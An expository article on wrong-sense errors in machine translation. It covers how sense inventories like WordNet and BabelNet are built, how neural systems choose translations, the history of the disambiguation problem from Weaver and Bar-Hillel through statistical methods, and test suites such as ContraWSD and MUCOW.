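# Word-sense errors in neural machine translation

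## What is a wrong-sense error in translation?

A wrong-sense error happens when a word has more than one meaning and a machine translation system translates a meaning that the writer did not intend. It is one of several kinds of mistake that these systems make when they translate text from one language into another. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day, as Jurafsky and Martin note in *Machine Translation* (2026). Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which learn from large amounts of human text rather than from rules written by a linguist.

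A wrong-sense error is a translation that renders a real sense of the source word, but not the one intended. In "He poured a shot of whiskey," for example, a shot is a small drink. A good Italian translation is *Versò un goccio di whiskey*, where *goccio* literally means "drop." *DIBIMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that some systems instead wrote *Versò uno sparo di whiskey*, but *sparo* means "gunshot." A German translation needs a word like *Gläschen* (a little glass) or *Schlückchen* (a little sip), and would be wrong if it used *Injektion* (a medical injection) or *Schlag* (a blow). *Sparo* would be a good translation of "shot" in a police report, as *Injektion* would be in a clinic.

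### Senses and lists of senses

A word sense is one of the distinct meanings a word can have. The textbook definition, from *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), is "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". Dividing meanings into discrete senses is difficult because they shade into one another, so dictionary compilers have to decide where one sense ends and another begins. One test for whether two uses are separate senses is to combine them in a single sentence. An airline can serve breakfast, and it can serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests that "serve" has two senses there rather than one broad one.

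A word with more than one sense is polysemous. Some linguists use that term only when the senses are related, as when "bank" means a financial firm or the building it occupies. They use "homonymy" when the senses are unrelated, as with the firm and the side of a river. Jurafsky and Martin use "polysemy" for both, which is convenient in the study of translation because a system can confuse related senses as easily as unrelated ones.

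To count senses, researchers need a fixed list of them, called a sense inventory. The standard one for English is WordNet, which groups near-synonyms into sets called synsets, each with a short definition. A word has as many senses as there are synsets that contain it. The noun "bass" has eight, five to do with music (the lowest part of the range, a singer, an instrument and so on) and three with fish. *Homonymy Information for English WordNet* (2022) points out that WordNet does not mark the singer and the fish as further apart in meaning than two of the fish senses. BabelNet extends synsets to multiple languages. Its synset for the drink sense of "shot" contains English "shot" and "nip", Spanish *chupito* and *trago*, and Italian *bicchierino* and *goccio*, so researchers can look up candidate translations for each sense.

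Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of picking the sense a word has in a given sentence, and people who do it by hand soon run into the limits of the sense inventory, the list of senses they choose from. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a web page that tells users to type into an "input field". An earlier set of labels had marked "input" as a component of production. Of three reviewers, one preferred the sense of a signal that goes into an electronic system, and two answered that no listed sense applied. Their answer was reasonable, because WordNet has no sense for a box on a screen in which one types. In other cases, the inventory draws distinctions too fine for the annotators to apply. Any "wrong sense" judgment based on an inventory inherits these faults.

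### Which ambiguities matter to a translator

A translation system has to produce words in another language, not label senses, so a distinction between senses matters only where the target language has different words for them. In Spanish, the fish called "bass" is *lubina* and the instrument is *bajo*, so confusing them is a clear error. But *bajo* is also the word for the singer and the voice, so a system can confuse these three of WordNet's eight senses of "bass" without changing the Spanish word.

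An ambiguous word can be easy to translate into one language and hard to translate into another, because some target languages have a word that covers the same senses. German *Schuss* comes from the same root as English "shoot", and Wiktionary lists a gunshot, a drug injection and a dash of liquid among its meanings, the last with the example *Cola mit einem Schuss Rum*. A system could therefore write *Schuss* in the whiskey sentence without identifying which sense of "shot" was meant, and a German reader would still understand it as a drink. Campolungo and colleagues accept *Schuss* as a good translation. Italian has no such word, so the system must choose between *goccio* (a drop of drink) and *sparo* (a gunshot). Something similar happens from German to English with *Stelle*, which can mean a job or a place, since English "position" covers both.

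Some English words that speakers do not think of as ambiguous have several translations in the target language. German has *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for one outside. Mandarin has *gege* for an older brother and *didi* for a younger one. English "leg" becomes *jambe* in French if it belongs to a person, *patte* if it belongs to an animal, *pied* if it belongs to a chair and *étape* if it is part of a journey. A sense inventory built for English alone is a poor guide to cases like "brother", where the translator needs to know whether the brother is older or younger, which no English dictionary would treat as a difference in meaning.

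One response is to use the translations themselves as the sense inventory. For English to Spanish, "bass" would then have the senses *lubina* and *bajo*, and translated texts would supply the labels without manual annotation. *A new semantically annotated corpus with syntactic-semantic and cross-lingual senses* (2026) describes this as common practice in multilingual WSD, but combines the translations with entries from a French dictionary that separates senses by grammar and meaning. This second source can help when one translation covers several senses. The label *Schuss*, for example, would cover both the drink and the gunshot, so a researcher could not tell which sense the system had used.

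### Rare senses of common words

Some senses of a word are more common than others. The verb "call" usually means to give a name or to get in touch with someone, but in "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" it means to stop at a place on a route. Many systems translated it with one of the more common meanings when Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024), in *DIBIMT*, tested them on an enlarged version of the 2022 benchmark, a hand-checked set of English sentences with ambiguous words. *DIBIMT* ranks a word's senses by their counts in SemCor, a body of English text in which annotators have marked the WordNet sense of each word. The top-ranked sense is called the most frequent sense, and a rare sense is one that accounts for a small share of the word's uses.

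Martelli and colleagues describe the ranking of a word's senses by frequency as Zipfian, after the linguist George Zipf. In the simplest form of Zipf's law, the second sense occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often as the first, and so on. If "call" had ten senses and followed the law exactly, the first would account for about 34% of its uses and the tenth for about 3%. Measured frequencies are also skewed toward the most frequent sense. A program that ignored the sentence and always chose that sense would have been right 57% of the time in the Senseval-2 evaluation of 2001 and 51.4% of the time in the SemEval evaluation of 2007.

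A word sense is rare only relative to some body of text. According to *BALANCER* (2026), a few meanings dominate general usage while many others appear only in narrow domains. In a shipping newspaper, for example, "call" in the sense of stopping at a port is ordinary. How common a sense is also depends on the age of the text. Most of the text in SemCor dates from 1961, so it is a poor source for counting how often "mouse" means the computer device.

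A rare sense is different from a rare word. A system may have trouble with "cathexis", a term from Freud's psychology, because it has rarely seen the word. "Call" is one of the most common verbs in English, but the system has seen it nearly always in sentences about names and telephones, and those examples make it more likely to choose the wrong translation when "call" has a rarer sense. Rare words also tend to have only one sense. Penn, in *Word sense disambiguation*, lecture slides from the University of Toronto, reports that 79% of the words in WordNet have only one sense, yet 84% of the running words in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, have more than one. Ambiguity is therefore concentrated in the words that people use most.

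### How a neural system arrives at a word

A neural machine translation (NMT) system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Some corpora come from public bodies, such as Europarl, which is drawn from European Parliament proceedings and has 400,000 to 2 million sentences for each of 21 languages. Others come from the web, such as ParaCrawl, which has 223 million sentence pairs. These corpora don't label word senses, so if an English sentence contains "shot" and its Italian translation contains *goccio*, that pairing is the system's most direct clue to the sense of "shot".

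Neural translation systems usually use a Transformer with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Software first cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes a weighted portion of the other vectors into each vector, with weights that depend on learned parameters. The vector for "shot" starts out the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position, but by the last layer it can include information from "poured" and "whiskey" when those words appear in the sentence.

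The decoder then writes the translation from left to right, one token at a time. It applies attention to what it has written so far and, through a further step called cross-attention, to the encoder's vectors. Jurafsky and Martin give the formula:

CrossAttention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q comes from the decoder's current state, and K and V come from the encoder's output. Multiplying Q by K gives every source token a score. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The result is an average of the values V, weighted most heavily toward the source tokens that matter for the next word. Martelli and colleagues stress that the decoder has no direct access to the source sentence. Any information that distinguishes a drink from a gunshot has to reach the decoder through the encoder's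 vectors.

At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Stap (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, writes the probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x as a product over these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network so that this product is high for the human translations in the corpus. The penalty for each token in a human translation is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the network gave *goccio* a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The formula has no term for senses, so a wrong noun that ruins the sentence gets the same penalty as a wrong preposition if the network gave the correct words the same probability.

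The trained system still has to turn its probabilities into one sentence, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss a more probable sentence. In the whiskey example, Italian requires *un* before *goccio* but *uno* before *sparo*, so the choice of article limits which noun can follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *Versò* the model gives *uno* a probability of 0.5 and *un* 0.4, and that it then gives *sparo* 0.4 after *uno* but *goccio* 0.7 after *un*. Going step by step, the system writes *uno sparo*, with a combined probability of 0.20, although *un goccio* would have had 0.28. Beam search is the standard remedy. It keeps the k best partial translations at each step, commonly 5 to 10, and chooses among the finished ones at the end. With k set to 2, it keeps both articles and ends up choosing *un goccio*. A wider search doesn't help if the model gives the gunshot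 translation the higher total probability.

Unlike an NMT system, a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4 normally has a decoder and no separate encoder. It is trained mainly to predict the next token in ordinary, untranslated text, which Stap describes as vastly more abundant than parallel text. Its training data therefore includes a great many untranslated English sentences about bars and bartenders that contain "shot". Developers may add some training on translations afterwards. To get a translation, the user asks for one in a prompt. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025) gives the example "Translate this sentence from English to German", followed by the sentence, with no sample translations to imitate. The request, the source sentence and the translation so far form a single sequence, and attention within that sequence replaces the cross-attention of an NMT system.

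### Other ways to get an ambiguous word wrong

A system can fail on an ambiguous word without choosing a wrong sense. Martelli and colleagues sorted translation mistakes by hand into wrong-sense errors, omissions, untranslated words and hallucinations. The systems they examined date from 2024 or earlier, but the categories do not depend on which systems were examined.

A wrong-sense error occurs when a system translates a word according to a meaning it doesn't have in that sentence. For example, Google Translate rendered "The pitcher delivered the ball" in Dutch as *De werper leverde de bal af*. The Dutch sentence is grammatical, and *afleveren* can translate "deliver", but in the sense of delivering a parcel. The translation should have used *gooien* ("to throw").

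M2M100, a model that covers 100 languages, made mistakes of the other kinds. It translated "We drew last time we played" into Italian as *L'ultima volta abbiamo giocato* ("the last time we played"), omitting the draw. Some omissions do little damage. DeepL and Google Translate both translated "She needed a fix of chocolate" into Bulgarian as the equivalent of "She needed chocolate", which loses little more than a shade of meaning. When M2M100 translated "You'd better back up these files" into German, it left the verb in English, ending the sentence with *backup* instead of *sichern*.

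Hallucinations are harder to distinguish from wrong-sense errors. M2M100 translated "The soldier acquitted herself well in battle" as *Il soldato si è goduto bene nella battaglia*, using a verb that means to enjoy. WordNet lists two senses of "acquit", to declare someone not guilty and to behave in a certain way. The word never means to enjoy, so this translation is a hallucination. If the Italian had said that a court cleared the soldier, it would have been a wrong-sense error, because that is a real meaning of "acquit" that doesn't fit this sentence.

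The distinction between a wrong-sense error and a hallucination depends on which senses the inventory lists, so it is only as reliable as the inventory. If a translation used the text-box meaning of "input" where the writer meant labour and raw materials, any reader would call it a wrong-sense error. But an annotator who went strictly by WordNet would not find the text-box sense there and might label the translation a hallucination.

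## Why was choosing the right sense long seen as a core problem of machine translation?

Early researchers saw ambiguous words as a central obstacle because dictionaries gave several translations for many words, and a program that looked them up had no way to choose. Some researchers expected a few neighbouring words to be enough to identify the right translation, while others thought the program would need knowledge of the world. From the 1990s, when systems began to learn from translated text, researchers argued instead over whether a system needed a separate component for word-sense disambiguation (WSD).

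### A word seen through a hole

In his memorandum *Translation*, Weaver (1949) recalled asking the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1947 whether a computcould translate. Weaver had named multiple meanings as a difficulty and suggested starting with scientific text, where he expected fewer of them. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. He also pointed out that Basic English, a version of English with a small vocabulary, relies heavily on words like "get". Weaver answered that a machine could store "get up" and "get over" as single words, and that storing every pair of words from a 2,000-word vocabulary would take only four million entries.

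The memorandum also makes a more general proposal, which is to work out a word's meaning from the words around it. Someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide can't tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". Widening the hole shows the reader N words on either side as well. Weaver thought some N must be large enough to settle the meaning, because anyone who has read a whole well-written book knows what its middle word means. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning often enough.

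Weaver expected N, the number of words of context needed on each side of a word, to vary by subject. It might be zero in a mathematical article, where nearly every word has one meaning, and higher in sociology. It could also differ from word to word, since "he" and "the" need no context, and he wondered whether the nearest nouns would be more useful than the nearest words. With N = 5 and a vocabulary of 2,000 words, a dictionary of all possible contexts would need about 2 × 10³⁶ entries, one for each possible string of eleven words. Weaver called such numbers "horrifying" and hoped for another way to use the context, but he did not have one. He thought a translation with a known percentage of error was almost certainly attainable, though a perfect one almost certainly was not.

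### How much context readers need

*An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context* (Kaplan, 1955) tested Weaver's question on human readers. Kaplan, a philosopher, had written it for the RAND Corporation in 1950. He chose 140 nouns, verbs and adjectives from sentences in ten books on mathematics and its applications, and gave seven readers a list of ten meanings for each word, some real and the rest fillers. For "assume", the list included the real senses "suppose" and "feign" and the filler "snatch, seize".

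The readers first marked the meanings that each word could have on its own. Later they saw it in one of seven contexts, from a single neighbouring word to the full sentence, and marked the meanings that still seemed possible. Given one preceding word, readers kept 75% of the senses they had first marked. They kept 47% with one word on each side, 44% with two on each side, and 47% with the full sentence. Neighbours such as "of" and "the" helped less than content words. In the best conditions, with accurate readers and at least one content word nearby, the number of senses per word fell from about five and a half to one and a half or two.

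This result seems to support Weaver, because two words on each side narrowed down the senses about as much as a whole sentence. But Kaplan counted how many senses the readers kept and had no answer key for the words in context, so a reader who kept only one wrong sense would have scored very well. He also left out homonyms, such as the "blow" that means a gale and the "blow" that means a hit, though he expected context to separate those more easily.

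One of his comparisons is evidence against Weaver's view. With the full sentence in view, the most accurate readers kept 26% of the senses and the least accurate kept 76%. They all had the same kind of text, so much of the difference must have come from the readers. A program would also need some source for what the readers contributed.

Ambiguity was also common in the texts that sponsors most wanted translated. In *Semantic Ambiguity*, Harper (1957) analysed a page of Russian scientific writing and found that 75 of its 266 running words (28%) still had more than one possible translation. A glossary made for the subject only partly solved the problem.

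### The box in the pen

The best-known argument that machines could not solve the problem comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His target was fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human translator's. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asks the reader to imagine a boy, Little John, who is looking for his toy box. He finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could, and his reasoning goes like this:

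1. The words around "pen" do not settle its sense for a program, even if the program can store the whole paragraph or the whole book.
2. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen.
3. A computer cannot have such knowledge, because it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.

The first step was partly a reply to Weaver. Bar-Hillel accepted that a person who reads enough of a book can work out the sense of any word in it, but only because the person is intelligent. It doesn't follow that the same text is enough for a computer. This is a fair criticism of Weaver, but it doesn't prove that the text is insufficient, and the example is weak evidence that it is. "Toy" and "Little John" appear nearby, and both have more to do with playpens than with writing. A program that merely counted such associations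 could get the right answer without knowing the size of anything.

Bar-Hillel gave a better example further on. The French for "pen" is *plume*, the writing tool, in "The pen was in the inkstand", but not in "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that ignores word order must translate "pen" the same way in both and get one wrong. Simple word association is therefore not enough, but the example leaves open what a program could do if it used word order and had access to a great many sentences about things inside other things.

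The second step is probably right about people, but a program might work differently. Writers rarely describe anything larger than an ink cartridge as being inside a writing pen, so ordinary text contains a good deal of indirect evidence about how big pens are. A program could learn which things turn up "in the pen" and choose the right translation without representing size at all, though it might not understand the sentence.

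Bar-Hillel thought the third step hardly needed discussion. He argued that people know infinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. But as he says, people infer these facts when they need them and do not store them. A machine's encyclopedia would therefore not have to be infinite either. He granted that a machine that made the same inferences was conceivable, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to build one. That reasonably described research in 1960, but it cannot support a claim about every imaginable program.

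He also assumed that someone would have to supply the knowledge, but LLMs learn much of it from text. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports that the leading LLMs now choose senses about as well as specialized WSD systems, though they often misjudge the less common senses.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might not contain any. He thought their frequency didn't matter, because if they occurred at all, a system could not guarantee human quality without a human editor. This standard is too strict, since human translators also make mistakes. If the aim is a tolerable error rate, as it was for Weaver, the frequency of hard cases matters a great deal.

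His more ordinary evidence was stronger in this respect. He estimated that, in an average scientific sentence of twenty Russian words, no method could safely leave fewer than five or six words with several English translations. That is 25% to 30% of the words, about the share Harper had counted on his sample page. Even four such words with three translations each give 81 versions of the sentence. Bar-Hillel warned that researchers who had cut tens of thousands of versions down to about eighty were wrong to think they had done most of the work. He wanted them to build partly automatic systems, with a person to correct the output.

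### The ALPAC report

The US government asked for a review soon afterwards. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. It published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, according to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of that report.

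In the National Academies chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, the committee wrote that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, "and none is in immediate prospect". It printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system listed alternative translations, so the seeds in an experiment included "wheat, peas, onion/bow", because Russian *luk* means both. The US Air Force's system also printed "onion/bow", but it chose a single sense for other words and made the same kind of wrong-sense errors as modern systems, such as "cages of different fabrics" where the article was about cells of different tissues.

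The committee also cited a reading test using unedited machine translations in physics. Readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee blamed unnatural constructions and word order first, then strange or multiple translations of single words, so ambiguous words were not the main cause.

Others saw meaning as the central problem. The committee quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who had written in 1964 that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand what they were translating. The committee favoured research on language for its own sake but did not expect it to improve practical translation soon. When Science (1967) reported on the findings, it described a loss of enthusiasm for machine translation, and few US institutions still had projects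 in the field.

### One question per word

Statistical systems came at the problem differently. Their designers did not write rules for choosing a translation but estimated probabilities from a parallel corpus. A group at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in English and French. To translate a French sentence F, their system looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

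P(E) × P(F | E)

The first factor comes from a language model, which estimates how likely E is as a piece of English. The second comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely F is as a translation of E.

*Word-Sense Disambiguation Using Statistical Methods* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1991) shows how a statistical system could settle an ambiguity without any notion of a word sense. The French verb *prendre* usually means "take", but with *décision* English needs "make". The system correctly translated *Je vais prendre la décision* as "I will make the decision". Its translation model gave "take" a higher probability, but its language model, which used three-word sequences, gave "make the decision" a much higher probability than "take the decision". The system mistranslated *Je vais prendre ma propre décision* as "I will take my own decision" because two words now separated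 the verb from the noun. No three-word sequence contained both, so the system chose the more common translation of *prendre*.

The remedy was to label *prendre* with one of two senses before translation, based on the answer to a yes/no question about one other word in the sentence. For French words, the question could concern any of seven things, including the word to the left, the first noun to the right and the tense of the verb. An algorithm divided the possible values, such as different nouns, into two groups, then divided the English translations into two groups to match. It regrouped each in turn until the answer gave as much information as possible about the translation. The best question for *prendre* concerned the first noun to its right. *Décision* and *parole* (as in making a speech) fell into one group, *mesure* and *note* into the other. "Make" was three times as likely a translation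 with the first group as with the second. This result fit Weaver's guess that nearby nouns might be more useful than nearby words.

Brown and colleagues made such questions for the 500 most common English words and the 200 most common French ones. They then translated 100 parliamentary sentences of at most ten words and judged 45 of the results acceptable, against 37 without the questions. This was a pilot experiment with short sentences, the team graded the results itself, and a difference of eight in a hundred could be due to chance. The method was also very limited, because a yes/no question gives at most one bit of information and the uncertainty about a common word's translation could be as high as five bits.

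### The dispute over a separate module

By the early 2000s, word sense disambiguation had become a separate field with its own competitions, and many of its researchers assumed that translation systems would eventually need their work. Carpuat and Wu (2005) tested this assumption in *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation* and were surprised by the result.

They connected the WSD system that had won the Chinese part of the Senseval-3 competition to a Chinese-to-English translation system trained on about a million sentences of United Nations text. The WSD system covered 20 Chinese words, with senses from HowNet, a sense inventory that includes English equivalents. In one version of the experiment, the translation system had to use an English equivalent of the predicted sense. In another, it translated as usual, and the equivalent then replaced the word it had chosen.

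Both versions made the translations worse as measured by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations of the same sentence. The system scored 13.1 on its own, 12.5 with replacement afterwards and 12.4 when it had to use the predicted sense. Adding more English equivalents for each sense did not help (12.3). WSD clearly raised the score for only two of the words.

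Some of the failures occurred even when the WSD system was right. For the Chinese *chongji*, it correctly chose "impact" over "shock", but the translation system could not fit "impact" into the sentence and produced "against Japan for peace constitution impact". Carpuat and Wu called this the "language model effect". If the system had been able to build a good phrase around the better word, it would probably have chosen that word in the first place. In another sentence, the unaided system wrote that the new president "will still face old problems". When it had to use "outdated" instead of "old", it wrote "will face problems still to be outdated".

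The experiment was small, with 175 test sentences. The WSD system had only about 37 training examples per word, and nobody had marked the correct senses in the test sentences. Nobody could therefore tell how much of the damage came from wrong predictions and how much from forcing the translation system to use the predictions.

Two papers in 2007 reported the opposite result. One of them, *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation* (Chan, Ng and Chiang, 2007), used Hiero, a stronger Chinese-to-English system that translated whole phrases and patterns of phrases. The "senses" of a Chinese word or two-word phrase were the English phrases that had translated it in the parallel corpus, not entries in a sense inventory. A classifier estimated the probability of each sense from the surrounding words, including those in the sentences before and after.

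Hiero scored each way of building a translation, D, by multiplying several measures of its quality, each raised to a power that set its importance:

w(D) = φ₁(D)^λ₁ × φ₂(D)^λ₂ × …

Chan and colleagues added the classifier's probability as one more φ. Since multiplying by a probability lowers the score, this alone would have biased Hiero against translations to which the classifier assigned a probability, so they added another φ that rewarded the use of the classifier's suggestions. An automatic procedure chose the weights λ by searching for the best BLEU score on a separate set of sentences. Hiero could therefore reject the classifier's suggestion when other evidence was stronger.

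BLEU rose from 29.73 to 30.30, a small but statistically significant gain. Of 919 test sentences, 374 improved, 318 got worse and 227 stayed the same. BLEU may have understated the benefit. One sentence scored worse even though the classifier had correctly supplied the missing words "unable to obtain", because the human translators had used phrases like "will not get".

The other paper, *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), came from Carpuat and Wu, the pair who had reported the failure. They made much the same changes to their own design. The WSD system now learned from the same parallel corpus as the translation system and chose among that system's candidate translations for every phrase, even articles and punctuation. BLEU rose from 20.41 to 20.92 on a large set of news sentences and by 0.17 to 1.14 points on three smaller sets of travel conversations.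 Seven other automatic measures also improved on all four sets.

### Why the result reversed

The 2005 module predicted HowNet senses, which did not match the choices the translation system had to make. For the Chinese word *lu*, one HowNet sense covers "path", "road", "route" and "way". Even when the module picked this sense correctly, the system still had to choose among the four English words, and that choice affected the translation. The 2007 designs predicted the English phrases themselves, so the system could use a correct prediction directly. They also had far more training data, from the same kind of text that the system had learned to translate.

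The other big change was that the system weighed the prediction along with many other pieces of evidence and no longer had to follow it. This made the "language model effect" less of a problem, because the system could ignore a prediction that it couldn't fit into a sentence. Predicting translations for longer phrases also helped. Carpuat and Wu's 2007 system translated one Chinese phrase as a unit and produced "No congressmen voted against him", while the system without these predictions translated it word by word and produced "Without any congressmen voted against him".

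The papers changed all these things at once, along with the underlying translation system, so they cannot show which change mattered most. They also don't show that dictionary senses help translation. Carpuat and Wu insisted that their new method was still real WSD because it used the kinds of context that WSD systems use. But they accepted that two of its "senses" might be synonyms, and a choice between synonyms is not a choice between dictionary senses. The dispute was partly about whether to call the method WSD. Letting more of the context influence the choice of English phrase did improve translation.

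### Neural systems drop the separate step

An NMT system goes further in this direction, with no classifier for ambiguous words and no fixed phrase table for it to choose from. Because attention spans the whole sentence, *prendre* and *décision* can affect each other even when they are ten words apart.

According to Navigli, WSD systems that learned from hand-labelled examples had been stuck at around 70% to 73% on the standard tests until neural encoders of this kind took them past 80%. Researchers who examined BERT, an encoder trained on untranslated text, found that its vectors for an ambiguous word often form separate clusters for the different senses. On average, a single fixed vector per word would account for less than 5% of the variation among that word's vectors. Navigli concludes that language systems may no longer need explicit WSD modules, and that WSD is now more useful for testing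 what models understand.

Training on translations alone pushes a system to separate two senses only if doing so helps it predict the target words. Brown and colleagues used the French noun *intérêt* in 1991 to explain why they ignored some senses. In German it becomes *Zins* when it means interest on a loan and *Interesse* when it means curiosity, so training penalises a French-to-German system for favouring the wrong one. English has "interest" for both, so a French-to-English system can confuse the two senses without penalty. Even where the translations differ, a rare sense seldom occurs in the parallel corpus, so the system is seldom penalised for missing it.

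The 2005 module at least produced a sense label that a researcher could compare with the right answer. An NMT system produces only a translation, so a tester has to infer the sense from it.

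## How can one test whether a system chose the right sense?

A tester can often infer the sense from a single word in the translation. The German noun *Schlange* means both a snake and a queue, so a system that translates it as "snake" in a sentence about people waiting in line has chosen the wrong sense. Correct translations are harder to recognise, because a system may use a synonym, a paraphrase or a different form of the word the tester had in mind. Early tests accepted one word or a short list for each item and marked everything else wrong. To avoid rejecting correct translations, later tests either give the system ready-made translations to compare or use much longer lists.

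### Scoring ready-made translations

Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017), in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*, presented a test in which the system writes nothing. An NMT system can compute the probability p(y | x) of any translation, including one that a person wrote. The test, ContraWSD, is contrastive, which means that it compares the probability of a correct translation with the probabilities of copies that have the wrong sense. Rios and colleagues built it in four steps:

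1. They collected German nouns with clearly different translations from the word tables of older statistical systems, and cleaned the list by hand.
2. They grouped translations that can stand in for one another. For *Schlange*, "snake" and "serpent" form one group, and "line" and "queue" form another.
3. They took sentences with these nouns, and their human translations, from parallel corpora.
4. A program made altered copies of each human translation by swapping in words from the other groups. "Got in the line for Extranjeros" became "got in the snake for Extranjeros" and "got in the serpent for Extranjeros".

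If r is the human translation and c₁ to cₙ are the altered copies, an item passes only if

p(r | x) > p(cᵢ | x) for every i

A model that ranked the three translations in the *Schlange* example at random would pass a third of the time. ContraWSD has about 7,200 German-to-English items covering 84 senses and 6,700 German-to-French items covering 71 senses. Rios and colleagues took up to 100 sentences for each sense, even the rare ones, so that a system that always preferred the most frequent sense would do no better than chance.

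The altered copies had to be wrong in meaning without being obviously wrong in grammar, so the program matched each replacement to the original in number and, for French, in gender. Rios and colleagues also left out German words whose form reveals the sense. For example, the article distinguishes *der Leiter* (leader) from *die Leiter* (ladder). *Schuld* can mean debt or guilt, but the plural *Schulden* can only mean debts, so they kept only the singular.

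One person for each language pair tried to pick the correct translation in a sample of 100 to 150 items, without seeing the surrounding text. They got about 96% right for English and 93% for French, so a system should not be expected to score 100%. For instance, nobody can tell from *Sehen Sie die Muster?* alone whether the speaker is asking about patterns or examples.

A system can pass a test item and still write the wrong word when it produces its own translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "got in the" the model gives "snake" a probability of 0.5 and "line" 0.3. If it picks the likeliest word at each step, it writes "snake". But the score of an existing translation also depends on the words that follow. If "for Extranjeros" has a probability of 0.2 after "line" and 0.05 after "snake", the human translation scores higher, 0.06 to 0.025, and the system passes the item.

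A model can also fail an item that it would translate correctly. It might give "queue" a probability of 0.8, "snake" 0.1 and "line" 0.05. It would write "queue", which is correct, but if the human translator wrote "line", the model could fail the item because it scores "line" below "snake".

Martelli and colleagues add that a model may reject an altered copy because it reads badly. "Got in the serpent" is odd English whatever the German sentence means, so a model could give it a lower probability without using the source. ContraWSD also cannot test most online translation services, because they do not let a tester see the probability of a given sentence.

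### Looking for known words in the output

Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2018), in *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, reused part of ContraWSD but let the systems translate the sentences. WMT is a yearly conference at which research groups and companies have their systems translate the same texts. The team made a list of English words for each sense of each German noun, and a program looked for these words in the translations. For *Absatz* in the sense of sales, the list included verb forms such as "sold" and "selling". The human translation showed which sense was right. There were four possible results:

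- If the program found only words for the right sense, the translation was correct.
- If it found only words for another sense, the translation was wrong.
- If it found both, a person checked the translation.
- If it found neither, a person also checked it.

A person had to judge about 5% of the translations and marked roughly a quarter of those correct. When the program found words for two senses of a noun in one translation, the noun had usually occurred twice in the source sentence. For example, one German sentence about hedge funds uses *Anlagen* twice to mean investments. One system correctly translated the first as "assets" but the second as "plants", as in factories.

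The method works only if no English word on the lists fits two senses of the same noun. The team therefore removed *Stelle*, because "position" fits more than one of its senses. After such removals, the suite had 20 nouns with 45 senses, in 3,249 sentence pairs.

The program did not match each English word to the German word it translated, so it could mark a wrong translation correct. *Rat* can mean advice or a council, and "counsel" is on the list for advice. If a system left out *Rat* in a sentence about legal advice but translated *Anwalt* (lawyer) as "counsel", the program would mark the item correct. Such cases are probably rare, because the system must both miss the noun and use a listed word elsewhere.

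The systems produce their own translations and the test uses no probabilities, so Martelli and colleagues seem mistaken when they write that the suite still has the drawbacks of contrastive scoring. A more serious weakness is that the suite covers only 20 nouns in one translation direction, although earlier analyses found that verbs and adverbs accounted for a substantial share of wrong word choices. The sentences also come from public corpora, and the team could not rule out that the online systems had been trained on them.

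### Building a test automatically

Hand-made lists take a lot of work, which limits how many words and languages a test can cover. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2019), in *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019*, had a program make the lists instead. It works like this:

1. It matches words across the sentence pairs of a parallel corpus and keeps source words with at least two translations that each occur ten times or more. For the German *Eingabe* it found "input" 177 times, "typing" 50 times and "petition" 21 times, but also "the" 13 times.
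2. It keeps only the translations that BabelNet also lists for the word, which gets rid of "the", and groups them by BabelNet synset. It merges groups that share a word. *Eingabe* as a factor of production and *Eingabe* as data entry become one sense, because "input" is in both groups.
3. It merges senses with similar meanings. Each synset has a vector, and the program combines two synsets if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, is above 0.3.
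4. It picks sentences for each remaining sense. The words in that sense's group count as correct translations and the words in the other groups as wrong ones.

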